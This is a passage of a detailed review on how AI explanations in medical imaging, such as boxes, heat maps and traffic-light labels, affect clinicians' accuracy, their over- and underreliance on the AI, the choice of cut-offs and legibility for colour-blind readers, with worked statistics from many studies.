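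The physicians first viewed each film without AI and, when ready, saw a suggested diagnosis. The suggestions were simulated, but the researchers presented them as coming from "ChestAId", a deep-learning tool about as good as experts. Every physician received correct advice on six films and wrong advice on two, chosen at random. Each suggestion came with a confidence score between 65% and 94%. One group saw boxes around the areas that had supposedly led to the diagnosis, while the other saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's film. Three radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation. The physicians could accept the suggestion, edit it or replace it with their own diagnosis.

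| AI advice | Physicians' accuracy with a box | Physicians' accuracy with a typical example | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% (541 of 583 readings) | 85.3% (617 of 723) | +7.5 points |
| Wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) | −2.5 points (not significant) |

Whether the advice was right mattered far more than how the display explained it. Physicians who saw bounding boxes scored 69 points lower on accuracy when the advice was wrong than when it was right.

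The benefit of boxes came mainly from two films with findings that are easy to overlook. With correct advice, 64% of physicians who saw a box diagnosed a rib fracture, compared with 46% of those who saw a typical example. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. On the other six films, the difference ranged from 2 percentage points in favour of the example to 9 in favour of the box. This pattern fits the idea that boxes mainly help people find abnormalities.

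The results for wrong advice varied more. When the AI reported pneumonia on a normal film, 21% of physicians who saw a box gave the correct answer, compared with 39% of those who saw an example. When it reported a nodule on the film with the rib fracture, 22% of the box group answered correctly, compared with 6% of the example group. Each figure comes from about 30 physicians, so chance could explain much of the variation.

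The averages can be used to work out how accurate an AI has to be before boxes produce more correct diagnoses than typical examples. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, boxes do better when

7.5p − 2.5(1 − p) > 0

which is true whenever p is above 0.25. If the AI is right 75% of the time, as in the experiment, the expected accuracy is 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with typical examples. Any product worth using should be right far more often than 25% of the time, so on these figures boxes win easily.

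That calculation doesn't show that boxes are safe, because the loss of 2.5 points comes from only 429 readings. Treating each reading as independent gives a rough range from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 6. If the loss were 11 points, the AI would have to be right almost 60% of the time for boxes to break even.

The calculation also counts every mistake as equally harmful. A doctor who accepts a wrong "normal" may send home a patient with a collapsed lung, while one who rejects a correct "normal" may only order an unnecessary scan. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the benefit of boxes is cancelled only if the mistakes they add when it is wrong are 27 times as harmful as those they prevent when it is right. If the true loss is 11 points, the figure is only about 6 times, which is plausible for some diagnoses.

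More importantly, no group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a box is better than a plain sentence naming the diagnosis. The physicians also gave no diagnosis before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show how many of their mistakes the wrong advice caused.

### Fast agreement, confidence and expertise

Prinster and colleagues also measured what they call simple trust, the speed at which a physician's final diagnosis aligns with the AI's advice or departs from it. Quick agreement gives a high score, and they describe it as "reliance without verification". Physicians who saw boxes scored higher than those who saw typical examples and spent about 4 seconds less on the advice, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

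The measure can't show whether a physician skipped the check or did it quickly. A box lets a physician confirm a rib fracture at a glance, while comparing two whole radiographs takes time. Quick agreement with wrong advice is more worrying, because a proper check should at least sometimes have exposed the mistake. Such agreement suggests some physicians took a precise-looking box as proof that it contained an abnormality.

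The physicians' accuracy and speed differed with the type of explanation, but it had no significant effect on how useful they rated the advice or how confident they said they were in their diagnosis. A hospital that had asked its doctors which display they found more useful would have missed these differences.

When the AI's advice was correct, physicians who were not radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only if the AI's confidence score was 80% or more, while radiologists did so only if it was below 80%. Prinster and colleagues suggest that boxes shown with high confidence especially swayed non-radiologists, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of examples shown with low confidence.

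The physicians may, however, have responded to the quality of the explanation rather than the confidence score. To make the tool realistic, the researchers drew tighter boxes at high confidence and looser ones at low confidence, and they paired low scores with less typical example images. The experiment therefore doesn't justify showing boxes to radiologists only when the AI is unsure.

### The same advice with and without a mark

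Other researchers have isolated the effect of a mark by giving the same advice with and without one. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 223 physicians in the United States and Canada eight chest radiographs with written findings and a diagnosis. Half of the radiographs also had arrows pointing to the area that supported the diagnosis. Radiologists prepared the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

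The arrows raised the accuracy of physicians in internal and emergency medicine by 5.7 points. Radiologists' gain of 3.4 points was not significant, perhaps because they were already right on most of the six films that the researchers could analyse, though they did seem to benefit on the hardest one. The non-radiologists also rated advice with arrows 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the arrows had little effect on either group's confidence in their diagnosis.

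All the advice in this experiment was correct. The researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice, so a display that made doctors accept everything would have scored 100%. The result shows that arrows reduce underreliance among doctors who don't specialise in imaging, but not whether those doctors can still recognise bad advice. *Do as AI say* (2021), an earlier experiment with the same radiographs, gives reason to doubt that they can, because it included wrong advice and physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to dismiss it.

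Marking the image may add little for experts who already have the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from May 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not significant. The neurosurgeons saw the three versions one after another, so some of the improvement may come from looking at the scan again.

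Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of wrong advice in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* Six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan to look for lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the researchers supplied simulated AI results, which were wrong on 12 films (eight false alarms and four missed cancers). In one of these three sessions, a box marked the suspicious region.

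| On films where the AI was wrong | No AI | AI result without a box | AI result with a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists missed the cancer | 2.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| Radiologists ordered an unnecessary CT scan | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

The figures without a box come from the session in which the radiologists believed, as they did in the session with boxes, that the AI's results would stay on file. Wrong advice increased errors much more than the box reduced them. The difference of 12 points in missed cancers was statistically significant, but it rests on four films read by six radiologists, and amounts to about three readings out of 24. It is also hard to explain, because the AI has nothing to box when it misses a cancer, so the radiologists saw no box on those films in either session. Unconvincing boxes on other films may have made them more sceptical of the software in general.

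*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a 2023 pilot study in mammography, found that radiologists made a correct diagnosis 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and an incorrect one 72% of the time when it was incorrect. Radiologists who could open a heat map did so often, and frequently before looking at the AI's suggestion. This didn't measurably improve their decisions, as diagnostic error did not differ significantly between the experimental groups.

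HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes an experiment on skin disease published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Clinicians resisted wrong advice better, and performed best overall, when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation.

The evidence that marks on the image help clinicians is much stronger when the AI is right than when it is wrong. A mark can still reveal an error if it surrounds healthy tissue, but it gives little protection when the AI misjudges a real abnormality, as it may on a mammogram or a photograph of a skin lesion. The mark then directs the clinician to something that does look suspicious, which makes the wrong conclusion more believable.

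### Heat maps that revealed a biased model

Clinicians could in principle use a heat map to catch an AI that is relying on the wrong information, such as when the software diagnoses pneumonia but the colour lies over the bones. The FDA has asked developers to make the logic of their tools transparent so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The same source describes a 2023 study in which the computer scientist Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether such a review works.

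The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, none of them recruited as imaging specialists. They reviewed real cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a patient history, test results and a chest radiograph, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each participant saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and some with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or older. Half the participants also saw heat maps of the areas on which the model had based its prediction.

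| AI predictions | Clinicians' accuracy without a heat map | Clinicians' accuracy with a heat map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| From the standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| From a biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in the patients over 80. For a model biased to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients, they highlighted body fat, as Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, explained in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Clinicians who saw these heat maps were still about 9 percentage points less accurate than they were without AI. Accuracy was roughly 2 points higher than with the same predictions alone, but this difference was not significant, and the data are compatible with a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

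Unlike Prinster and colleagues, Jabbour's team measured clinicians' accuracy without AI, so their figures show when using the AI improves accuracy. With heat maps, it does so only if the AI behaves like the standard model in more than about 67% of cases. Without heat maps, the threshold is about 80%. Heat maps may therefore widen the range in which the AI is useful, but they fall far short of making a biased model harmless.

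Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the heat map and what it is meant to communicate. Heat maps often miss the lesion even when the prediction is correct, so a clinician who sees colour over the ribs could easily take it for an imprecise map of the lung underneath. Clinicians who have learned to overlook stray colour when the prediction is correct will probably also overlook it when the prediction is wrong.

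### Ignoring correct advice and following wrong advice

Doctors in a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* lost more accuracy by ignoring correct AI advice than by following wrong advice, according to *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026). Most warnings about AI in medicine concern doctors who trust it too much. The trial appears to have been first reported in a preprint, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, November 2024). Both accounts describe 125 participants who each read 50 head CT scans under the same three conditions in 2023.

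Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced readers, including other doctors and medical trainees, decided whether each patient had bleeding inside the skull. In separate sessions, they read every scan without AI, with an AI prediction alone, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

Readers tended to reject correct advice when they were unsure, and annotations made them less likely to do so. The benefit was greatest on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Compared with no AI, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, which includes the effect of the prediction as well as the annotations. At that rate, a reader who is right on 80% of scans unaided would be right on about 88%. Readers also became more confident and rated annotated advice as more useful than the prediction alone. Annotations did not save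 a significant amount of time.

The finding about underreliance depends on how often the AI was right. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, u the share of correct advice that readers reject and o the share of wrong advice that they accept, underreliance causes p × u errors per case and overreliance causes (1 − p) × o. If the AI is right on 40 of 50 scans, readers who reject 10% of correct advice make 4 errors, and if they accept 30% of wrong advice, they make another 3. Underreliance causes more errors in total here, although each piece of wrong advice is three times as likely to cause an error as each piece of correct advice. If the AI were right on only 30 of the 50 scans, with the same rates of rejection and acceptance, underreliance would cause 3 errors and overreliance 6.

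Prinster and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite. Physicians who saw boxes made 42 mistakes in 583 readings with correct advice and 146 mistakes in 191 readings with wrong advice. But the tasks were different. A reader who rejects a wrong "bleeding" result is left with the right answer, "no bleeding". A physician who rejects a wrong diagnosis on a chest radiograph still has to find the right one, so some of the 146 mistakes may be the physicians' own wrong diagnoses.

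*Calibrating Reliance* (2026) adds evidence that underreliance is common. It covers more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI and spinal X-rays, who gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The advice raised their accuracy by only 2 percentage points on average, and rejecting correct advice was more common and more harmful than accepting wrong advice. These results concern AI advice in general and don't isolate the effect of marks on the image.

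Counting the two types of error still doesn't show which is more dangerous, because each can harm a patient in two ways.

| What the AI reports | What the reader does | Type of error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding, correctly | Rejects it | Underreliance | Missed bleed |
| No bleeding, correctly | Rejects it | Underreliance | False alarm |
| Bleeding, wrongly | Accepts it | Overreliance | False alarm |
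| No bleeding, wrongly | Accepts it | Overreliance | Missed bleed |

A mark appears only when the AI reports a finding, so a bleed that the AI misses has no mark to help the reader. A mark can lead the reader to accept a reported bleed whether or not it is real. Marks should therefore tend to reduce missed findings and increase false alarms.

In an experiment led by Novak (2026), 30 radiologists, emergency clinicians and radiographers from four NHS trusts in Britain read 150 head CT scans unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with commercial software that listed abnormalities and highlighted them on the relevant slices. Their sensitivity for critical abnormalities rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, but their specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. If 100 of 1,000 patients had a critical abnormality, the readers would detect about 7 more of them and raise about 50 more false alarms. That may be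 a good trade in an emergency department, where a second doctor can check the scan within minutes, but it would be a worse one if every false alarm led to a biopsy. The experiment did not test the list alone, so the highlighting may account for only part of the change.

Legal pressure could push doctors towards overreliance on AI. Doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, according to research reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). Bernstein and colleagues' experiment suggests that such concerns affect how radiologists read images. When the AI raised a false alarm without a box, the radiologists ordered an unnecessary CT scan in 86.0% of readings if they believed the AI's result would stay on file, and in 80.5% if they believed it would be deleted.

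Hospitals can influence how much clinicians rely on the AI by choosing when a mark appears. In the skin disease experiment, people relied on the AI more when they saw an explanation before forming their own opinion, and HospiMedica reports that the findings favour displays that ask for an initial diagnosis first. That should reduce overreliance, but it may increase underreliance, because people are reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given. The professionals in *Calibrating Reliance* gave their own answer first, and their main problem was rejecting correct advice. Reading the image first therefore suits tasks in which false alarms have serious consequences or the AI is often wrong. The case for showing the mark from the start is stronger when the AI is accurate and the main danger is an overlooked lesion.

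## How a score becomes red, amber or green, and what the colour means

Hospitals were putting colour labels on X-rays long before AI did. Since the 1980s, British radiographers, the staff who take the X-rays, have used a "red dot" to warn emergency doctors that a film looks abnormal. The doctor often has to treat the patient before a radiologist has reported the film, and the radiographer may have noticed something the doctor hasn't. *Reducing errors in the accident department* (Berman, de Lacey and colleagues, 1985) analysed radiographers' assessments of 1,628 consecutive patients. The radiographers missed abnormalities in 68 patients and the doctors in 63. Both groups missed them in 35 patients, so the radiographers had picked up abnormalities in 28 of the 63 patients where the doctors missed them.

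### From the red dot to the traffic light

Red dots were of limited use because they don't tell the doctor what the radiographer saw, according to *Artificial intelligence and radiographer preliminary image evaluation* (2024). A missing dot is even harder to interpret, because the radiographer may have thought the film was normal, been unsure, or given no opinion. *Radiographer abnormality detection schemes in the trauma environment* (Snaith and Hardy, 2008) surveyed British hospitals and found 284 sites with a scheme for flagging abnormal films, of which only 71 required radiographers to take part. The 275 sites with a red dot scheme used 21 different signals, including red stickers, stickers in other colours, asterisks and the typed words "red dot".

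Radiographers who did take part also missed fractures. *The accuracy of the red dot system* reports that one team put a red dot on 76% of fractures before a training course and 81% after it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

*Traffic Light* (Higgins and Wright, 2016) describes a three-week trial in which 39 radiographers at a busy NHS hospital had to label every emergency examination red for abnormal, green for normal or amber for unsure. A green label showed the doctor that someone had looked at the film and thought it normal, which a missing dot could not. The radiographers chose red or green for about a third of the 1,411 examinations, and their average accuracy on these was 93%, though individuals ranged from 60% to 100%.

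The other two thirds were amber. Fourteen of the 39 radiographers had marked every case amber and written no comments, so amber was now ambiguous, as a missing dot had been. It could mean that the radiographer had studied the film and was in doubt, or that they had not tried. An Australian scheme described in *Reducing risk in the emergency department* (2019) partly addressed this by giving radiographers four boxes to tick: "alert", "no alert", "unsure" and "outside scope". They also had to describe any abnormality in words.

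AI displays need the same distinctions. If a patient's name has no colour beside it, the software may have found nothing, failed to process the scan, or received a type of scan it doesn't analyse.

### How developers set the cut-offs

Software can assign a colour either by calculating a score and comparing it with cut-offs, or by picking the most likely of several classes, each of which the developer has given a colour.

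BoneView, fracture software from the French company Gleamer, uses two cut-offs but shows the levels with line styles rather than colours. According to the summary published by the FDA (2023), it draws a solid box around a region that scores above the higher cut-off and a dotted box around one that scores between the two. The whole examination gets one of four results: "FRACT" if there is at least one solid box, "DOUBT FRACT" if there are only dotted boxes, "NO FRACT" if there are no boxes, and "NOT AVAILABLE" if the software isn't intended for that kind of image. Gleamer chose the lower cut-off to catch subtle fractures and the higher one so that users could be confident in a solid box.

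We can work out what each level means from the summary's figures for adults. Sensitivity is 92.8% at the lower cut-off and 84.1% at the higher one, so 8.7% of examinations with a fracture get only a dotted box. Specificity is 81.1% at the lower cut-off and 93.2% at the higher one, so 12.1% of examinations without a fracture also get only a dotted box. Dividing 8.7% by 12.1% gives the likelihood ratio for a dotted box, which is the factor by which that result multiplies the odds of a fracture. The table applies the figures to 1,000 hypothetical adults, 250 of whom have a fracture.

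| Result | Patients with a fracture | Patients without a fracture | Share with a fracture | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid box | 210 | 51 | 80% | 12.4 |
| Dotted box only | 22 | 91 | 19% | 0.7 |
| No box | 18 | 608 | 3% | 0.09 |

In the summary, a dotted box is the middle level and marks a "suspicious area / subtle fracture", yet patients with only a dotted box are less likely to have a fracture (19%) than the average patient in this group (25%). They are still about seven times as likely to have one as patients with no box, so the film deserves a second look. But a clinician who takes a dotted box to mean "probably broken" will usually be wrong, and the same could be true of an amber label.

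Developers set very different cut-offs. Grand Challenge's *BoneView* (2025), a product listing based on the manufacturer's information, gives them as 90% and 50%. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* (2026) describes a planned display to warn that a child with pneumonia may need oxygen, which would turn red above 40% and green below 20%. A score of 45% would be red on the planned display and negative on BoneView.

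Both choices could be reasonable, because the right cut-off depends on the harm that each kind of mistake does. Let L be the harm of failing to act on a patient who has the condition, and C the harm of acting on one who doesn't. Acting is the better choice when the probability p satisfies

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C/(C + L)

If a missed cancer is 49 times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, the cut-off for a biopsy should be a 1 in 50 (2%) chance of cancer. A hospital that weighs the two harms differently needs a different cut-off, but the developer has usually already set one.

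Some developers instead choose how many patients will get each colour. *AI-Based Delirium Risk Prediction Compared With the Validated 4AT-Score Screening Tool* (2026) describes a hospital tool that shows red for patients from the 95th percentile of delirium risk upwards and yellow for those from the 85th to the 94th. *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial* (2025) describes a tool for online psychotherapy, which its developers calibrated on past patients to give equal numbers of red and green signals. Neither tool reads images, but an imaging product could use the same methods. A percentile rule keeps the number of alerts manageable, but red then means only that a patient's risk is higher than most other patients', and that risk may still be low.

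### What a colour leaves out

With cut-offs at 50% and 90%, a fracture that scores 89% gets the same label as one that scores 51% but a different label from one that scores 91%, so the labels don't reliably show how close two scores are.

Small differences in how a radiologist marks a lesion can also move a case into another category. *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018) examines software that scores breast lesions on ultrasound from 0 to 1 and divides the scores at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 into "benign", "probably benign", "suspicious" and "malignant". A radiologist first draws a rectangle around the lesion. Because two radiologists would not draw it identically, the researchers shifted the corners at random by up to 20%, 20 times for each of 500 lesions. The software's overall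 accuracy hardly changed, but about 3% of cases crossed the line between "probably benign" and "suspicious" in each direction. That line matters most because it often determines whether a patient has a biopsy.

Software that shows only the most likely class can leave out a serious alternative. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, illustrate this with BI-RADS, the standard system for reporting breast images. Its category 3, "probably benign", is for lesions with no more than about a 2% chance of cancer, and category 4A is for those with a somewhat higher chance. Suppose the software gives a lesion a 70% chance of being category 3 and a 30% chance of being 4A, and that 1% of category 3 lesions and 6% of 4A lesions are cancers. Of 1,000 such lesions, 700 would be category 3, with 7 cancers, and 300 would be 4A, with 18 cancers. The software would label all 1,000 "probably benign",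 although their overall risk of cancer is 2.5%, which is above the limit for that category.

Some of the lesions that the software puts in a category don't belong there. In this invented example, category 3 is the most likely class as soon as its probability passes 50%, but the risk of cancer doesn't fall to 2% until that probability reaches 80%. At 90%, the risk is 1.5%, and showing only the label does no harm. A colour is therefore a safe summary only when the risk is well away from the point at which the decision would change.

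The label can also be wrong if a clinic's mix of patients differs from the one the software was trained on. Humpherys and Jones give a hypothetical example in which the two categories occur in a ratio of 90 to 10 in the training data and 60 to 40 at the clinic. Correcting for this difference raises the same image's chance of being 4A from 30% to 72% and its risk of cancer from 2.5% to 4.6%, but uncorrected software still displays "probably benign".

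### Red, yellow and green boxes in oral cancer screening

In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (2026), Liu, Huang and colleagues tested a real AI system that combines boxes with colours. Trained non-specialist staff photographed the mouths of 602 people at screening events in eastern Taiwan between June and December 2025. The software drew a box around each lesion it found and classed the lesion as red, yellow or green. Three specialists then reviewed all 4,283 usable photographs and agreed on the correct category for each lesion.

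| AI colour | Meaning | Lesions given this colour | Specialists agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Refer to a specialist | 68 | 12 (18%) |
| Yellow | Arrange follow-up | 345 | 281 (81%) |
| Green | No action needed | 234 | 221 (94%) |

Red, the most alarming colour, was the least reliable. This is common in screening, where the condition is rare. Even the specialists found some lesions hard to classify. When Liu and colleagues counted only the cases on which all three specialists had agreed from the start, 10 of 22 red flags were correct.

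The specialists found 16 high-risk lesions, and the software marked 12 of them red, a sensitivity of 75%. It marked one of the other four yellow and one green, and missed two. The yellow lesion was mixed red and white, and the green one was near the edge of the photograph. A health worker who relied on the colours would have arranged follow-up for the yellow lesion and done nothing about the other three.

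The likelihood ratio shows how much evidence a red flag provides. The researchers counted 3,984 negative results, of which 56 were false red flags, a false positive rate of 1.4%. The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by this rate:

0.75 ÷ (56/3,984) ≈ 53

A red flag therefore multiplies the odds of a high-risk lesion by about 53, which is strong evidence. But the prevalence in this study was 0.4%, or odds of 16 to 3,984 (0.0040). A red flag raises those odds to 0.21, a probability of 0.21/1.21, or about 18%. If the prevalence were 5%, a red flag would raise the odds from 5 to 95 (0.053) to 2.8, a probability of about 74%.

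| Prevalence of high-risk lesions | Chance that a red flag is correct |
|---|---|
| 0.4% (this study) | 18% |
| 1% | 35% |
| 2% | 52% |
| 5% | 74% |

As with the pulmonary embolism flag, the display looks the same at every prevalence. A hospital could print beside each colour how often it has been correct in that hospital's own patients. *Making AI Severity Scores More Reliable in Radiology* (2025) recommends something similar for severity scores.

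The 74% figure is probably too high for a specialist clinic, even one where 5% of lesions are high-risk. Of the 3,984 negatives, 3,928 were photographs without any lesion, so the likelihood ratio of 53 mainly reflects how well the software distinguishes a dangerous lesion from a normal mouth. Most patients in a specialist clinic have a lesion. The specialists in the study rated 572 lesions as yellow or green. If all 56 false red flags were on these lesions, the false positive rate among them would be about 10% and the likelihood ratio about 8. At a prevalence of 5%, a red flag would then be correct only about 29% of the time.

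The study has other weaknesses. The specialists could see the AI's colours when they judged the lesions, which may have increased their agreement with it. They also did not have biopsy results for every lesion. There were only 16 high-risk lesions, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 90%. The analysis left out the 11% of photographs that were missing or too poor to use. Most importantly for the choice of display, the study had no comparison group, so it measured how accurate the colours were but not whether they led to better referrals.

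### Likelihood, severity, urgency and action

Red can mean that a finding is probably present, that it is advanced, that someone should look at it soon, or that the patient needs a particular test or treatment. These meanings often apply together, but not always. The invented cases below show the colour each meaning would produce.

| Case | Likelihood | Severity | Urgency | Action needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
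| Small but unmistakable pneumothorax in a stable patient | Red | Green | Amber | Amber: repeat the X-ray |
| 10% chance of a tear in the aorta | Green | Red | Red | Red: CT scan now |
| Old, healed rib fracture | Red | Green | Green | Green: none |
| Small lung nodule with a 60% chance of cancer | Amber | Green | Amber | Red: refer to a specialist |

The possible aortic tear is the most dangerous case for a display that colours by likelihood. A green label would correctly show that a tear was unlikely, but the patient could die if a doctor took it to mean that there was no hurry.

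Developers sometimes mix these meanings in a single scale. *Construction and validation of a preoperative malignancy risk prediction model* (2026) describes a model that uses ultrasound and clinical features to predict whether a mass on or near an ovary is cancerous. Its red zone means a high predicted probability of cancer, but the paper describes patients in this zone as "high-risk or critically ill" and needing immediate intervention. A woman whose mass is very likely to be cancer may feel well, and she needs a prompt referral rather than emergency treatment.

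Liu and colleagues defined their colours more clearly, by what should happen next. This definition suits health workers who must decide whether to refer someone but aren't trained to interpret a probability. It also makes the colour depend on local services, since the same lesion may call for a referral in one place and a repeat visit in another. A triage flag should instead reflect urgency, since it affects the order in which images are read.

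People also take a colour as a sign of how worried they should be. In interviews for *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021), members of the public found a traffic light scale easy to understand, but two of the six who saw it volunteered that green might make people careless. Green could have the same effect in a hospital, where the proposed oxygen display would show a child with a 19% chance of needing oxygen as green.

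### When a heat map and a label use the same colours

Most heat maps use red for the areas that influenced the result most or that the software rates as most suspicious. If a triage label also uses red for urgency, a clinician can see two reds with different meanings on one screen. The small pneumothorax in the table could have a bright red patch over the top of the lung and an amber label beside the patient's name. The clinician might think the two results disagree, when the patch shows location and the label shows urgency.

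The colours can be more confusing on a normal radiograph. Software often rescales each heat map to include its strongest colour, so a radiograph with a very low score can have a red patch and a green label. A clinician who trusts the patch may order an unnecessary scan, while one who has learned to ignore such patches may miss a real abnormality.

Some displays reverse the colours. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an experiment in which consumers compared cars using an AI chatbot, green highlighting marked measurements in which the AI had high confidence and red marked those with low confidence. Under that convention, a red box on a scan would mean "don't rely on this". Medicine has no common standard to prevent such conflicts. *Colour maps for representation of quantitative metrics in radiology* (2026) notes that colour schemes vary between software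 systems and that reading them correctly depends on what local users are accustomed to. A hospital that buys AI from several companies should therefore check that red means the same thing in all of them and that each label also states its meaning in words, such as "urgent" or "likely fracture".

In *Evidence-based XAI*, Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024) tested whether giving the colours of a heat map a clearer meaning would help. A physician in an earlier study pointed out that the usual red and blue map doesn't show at a glance which diagnosis the AI has made. The researchers therefore made "semantic" maps, which were red if the AI had found a fracture and blue if it had not, with stronger colour over the areas that mattered more.

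Eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists read 18 X-rays of vertebrae with results from a real AI model. Half saw the semantic maps and half saw the usual ones. Accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher with the usual maps, although an expert had found the idea behind the semantic ones more intuitive. The difference was about 10 points among physicians with less than five years' experience and a non-significant 4 points among the others. The researchers suggest that the physicians did better with colours they already knew.

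However, the group with the usual maps also received the AI's diagnosis in words, while the other group had to infer it from the colour. The written diagnosis may have caused the whole difference.

The result is also less certain than its reported p-value of 0.001 suggests. A gap of 5 points on 18 films is less than one film per physician, and the analysis resampled the scores of 16 people to create larger groups, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. The overall gap is also hard to reconcile with the reported gaps of 8.3 points for the more detailed maps and 5.6 points for the broader ones. Each physician saw nine of each, so the overall gap should lie between these two figures, but it is below both. The study is a good reason to test a new colour scheme before adopting it, but weak evidence that the traditional one is better.

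### Colour vision

About 8% of men and 0.4% of women have a colour vision deficiency, according to *Image-enhanced endoscopy improves visibility of endoscopic images* (2025), and the common inherited forms make red and green hard to tell apart. In a department with seven male and three female radiologists, the chance that at least one has a deficiency is 1 − 0.92⁷ × 0.996³, or about 45%. Many countries license doctors without testing their colour vision, so some may not know they have a deficiency. Trevino, Tichenor and colleagues tested 55 optometrists at a conference and found a deficiency in 15, four of whom had been unaware of it (*Effect of congenital color vision deficiency on the ability of optometrists*, 2025). Optometrists with a deficiency may have been more likely to volunteer, so this proportion is not a reliable estimate for the profession.

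It is unclear how much colour vision deficiency affects diagnosis. In Dutch research cited in the endoscopy paper, 8% of the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera had a deficiency, and it did not affect how accurately they diagnosed polyps. But polyps stick out from the surrounding tissue, so doctors can recognise them by shape. In *Assessing the Impact of Simulated Color Vision Deficiency on Ophthalmologists’ Ability* (2024), 41 eye doctors who looked at photographs altered to imitate the deficiency were less likely to notice orange pigment, which can help distinguish a melanoma in the eye from a harmless mole. People with a lifelong deficiency may have learned to use other clues, so the simulation could exaggerate the problem.

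These studies concern the colours of tissue, not of AI labels. Coloured dots in a list of patients may be harder to tell apart, because they don't differ in shape or texture. Drivers who can't distinguish red from green can still read a traffic light from the position of the lit lamp, but a dot in a list appears in the same place whatever its colour.

Triage levels can easily be marked so that colour-blind readers can tell them apart. BoneView's solid and dotted boxes remain distinguishable in black and white, and a label can include a word or a different shape for each level. A display can also use light and dark shades of one colour. Clinicians and families in *Identification of Requirements for a Postoperative Pediatric Pain Risk Communication Tool* (2022) raised the problem of colour blindness, and the researchers chose shades of blue. However, blue is a weaker alarm. Some of those clinicians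 wanted red because it would catch their attention, and in *From participatory design to clinical routine* (2026), half of the breast cancer patients asked about a display of their symptoms preferred traffic light colours to blue for the same reason.

### Colours compared with numbers

No published trial appears to have given clinicians the same medical images and AI results, with the results shown to some as colours and to others as numbers. In one of the closest experiments, Famiglini and colleagues compared a coloured diagnosis with a written one, but they also changed the heat map. Humpherys and Jones cite another in which suggested BI-RADS categories influenced radiologists even when the categories were wrong, but it did not test the same suggestions as probabilities.

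Outside imaging, *When performance is not enough* (2023) describes a study in which physicians estimated a patient's risk of infection, first from the records alone and then with an AI dashboard. The dashboard plotted the patient's risk score on a graph with traffic-light levels and listed the factors behind the prediction. Any change in the physicians' estimates could have come from the score, the colours or the list.

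People's preferences are better documented. In *Development and Usability of ADappt* (2019), clinicians who diagnose dementia wanted to describe test results to patients as simply normal or abnormal. The designers used red and green, but added grey for borderline results because the underlying measurements are continuous. Some of the general practitioners and people with experience of depression interviewed for *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice* (2024) also thought that low, medium and high were enough. One person with experience of depression said that people "glaze over" at percentages. These comments are about explaining results to patients, and a category that makes that conversation easier could still make a radiologist's decision worse.

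The main reason to show a number beside the colour is that a clinician can then see how close a patient's score is to the cut-off, which matters most when the decision is hard. This doesn't establish that clinicians would use the number well, and they could do so only if they knew what it measured.

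## What a triage flag does to the reading queue

A triage flag affects which examination a radiologist opens next, whereas boxes, heat maps and scores appear once the examination is open. Because American triage products are not allowed to mark a location, a radiologist who opens a flagged scan sees the same images as without the software. Moving a flagged patient up the queue shortens that patient's wait and lengthens the wait for others.

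### How much time a flag can save

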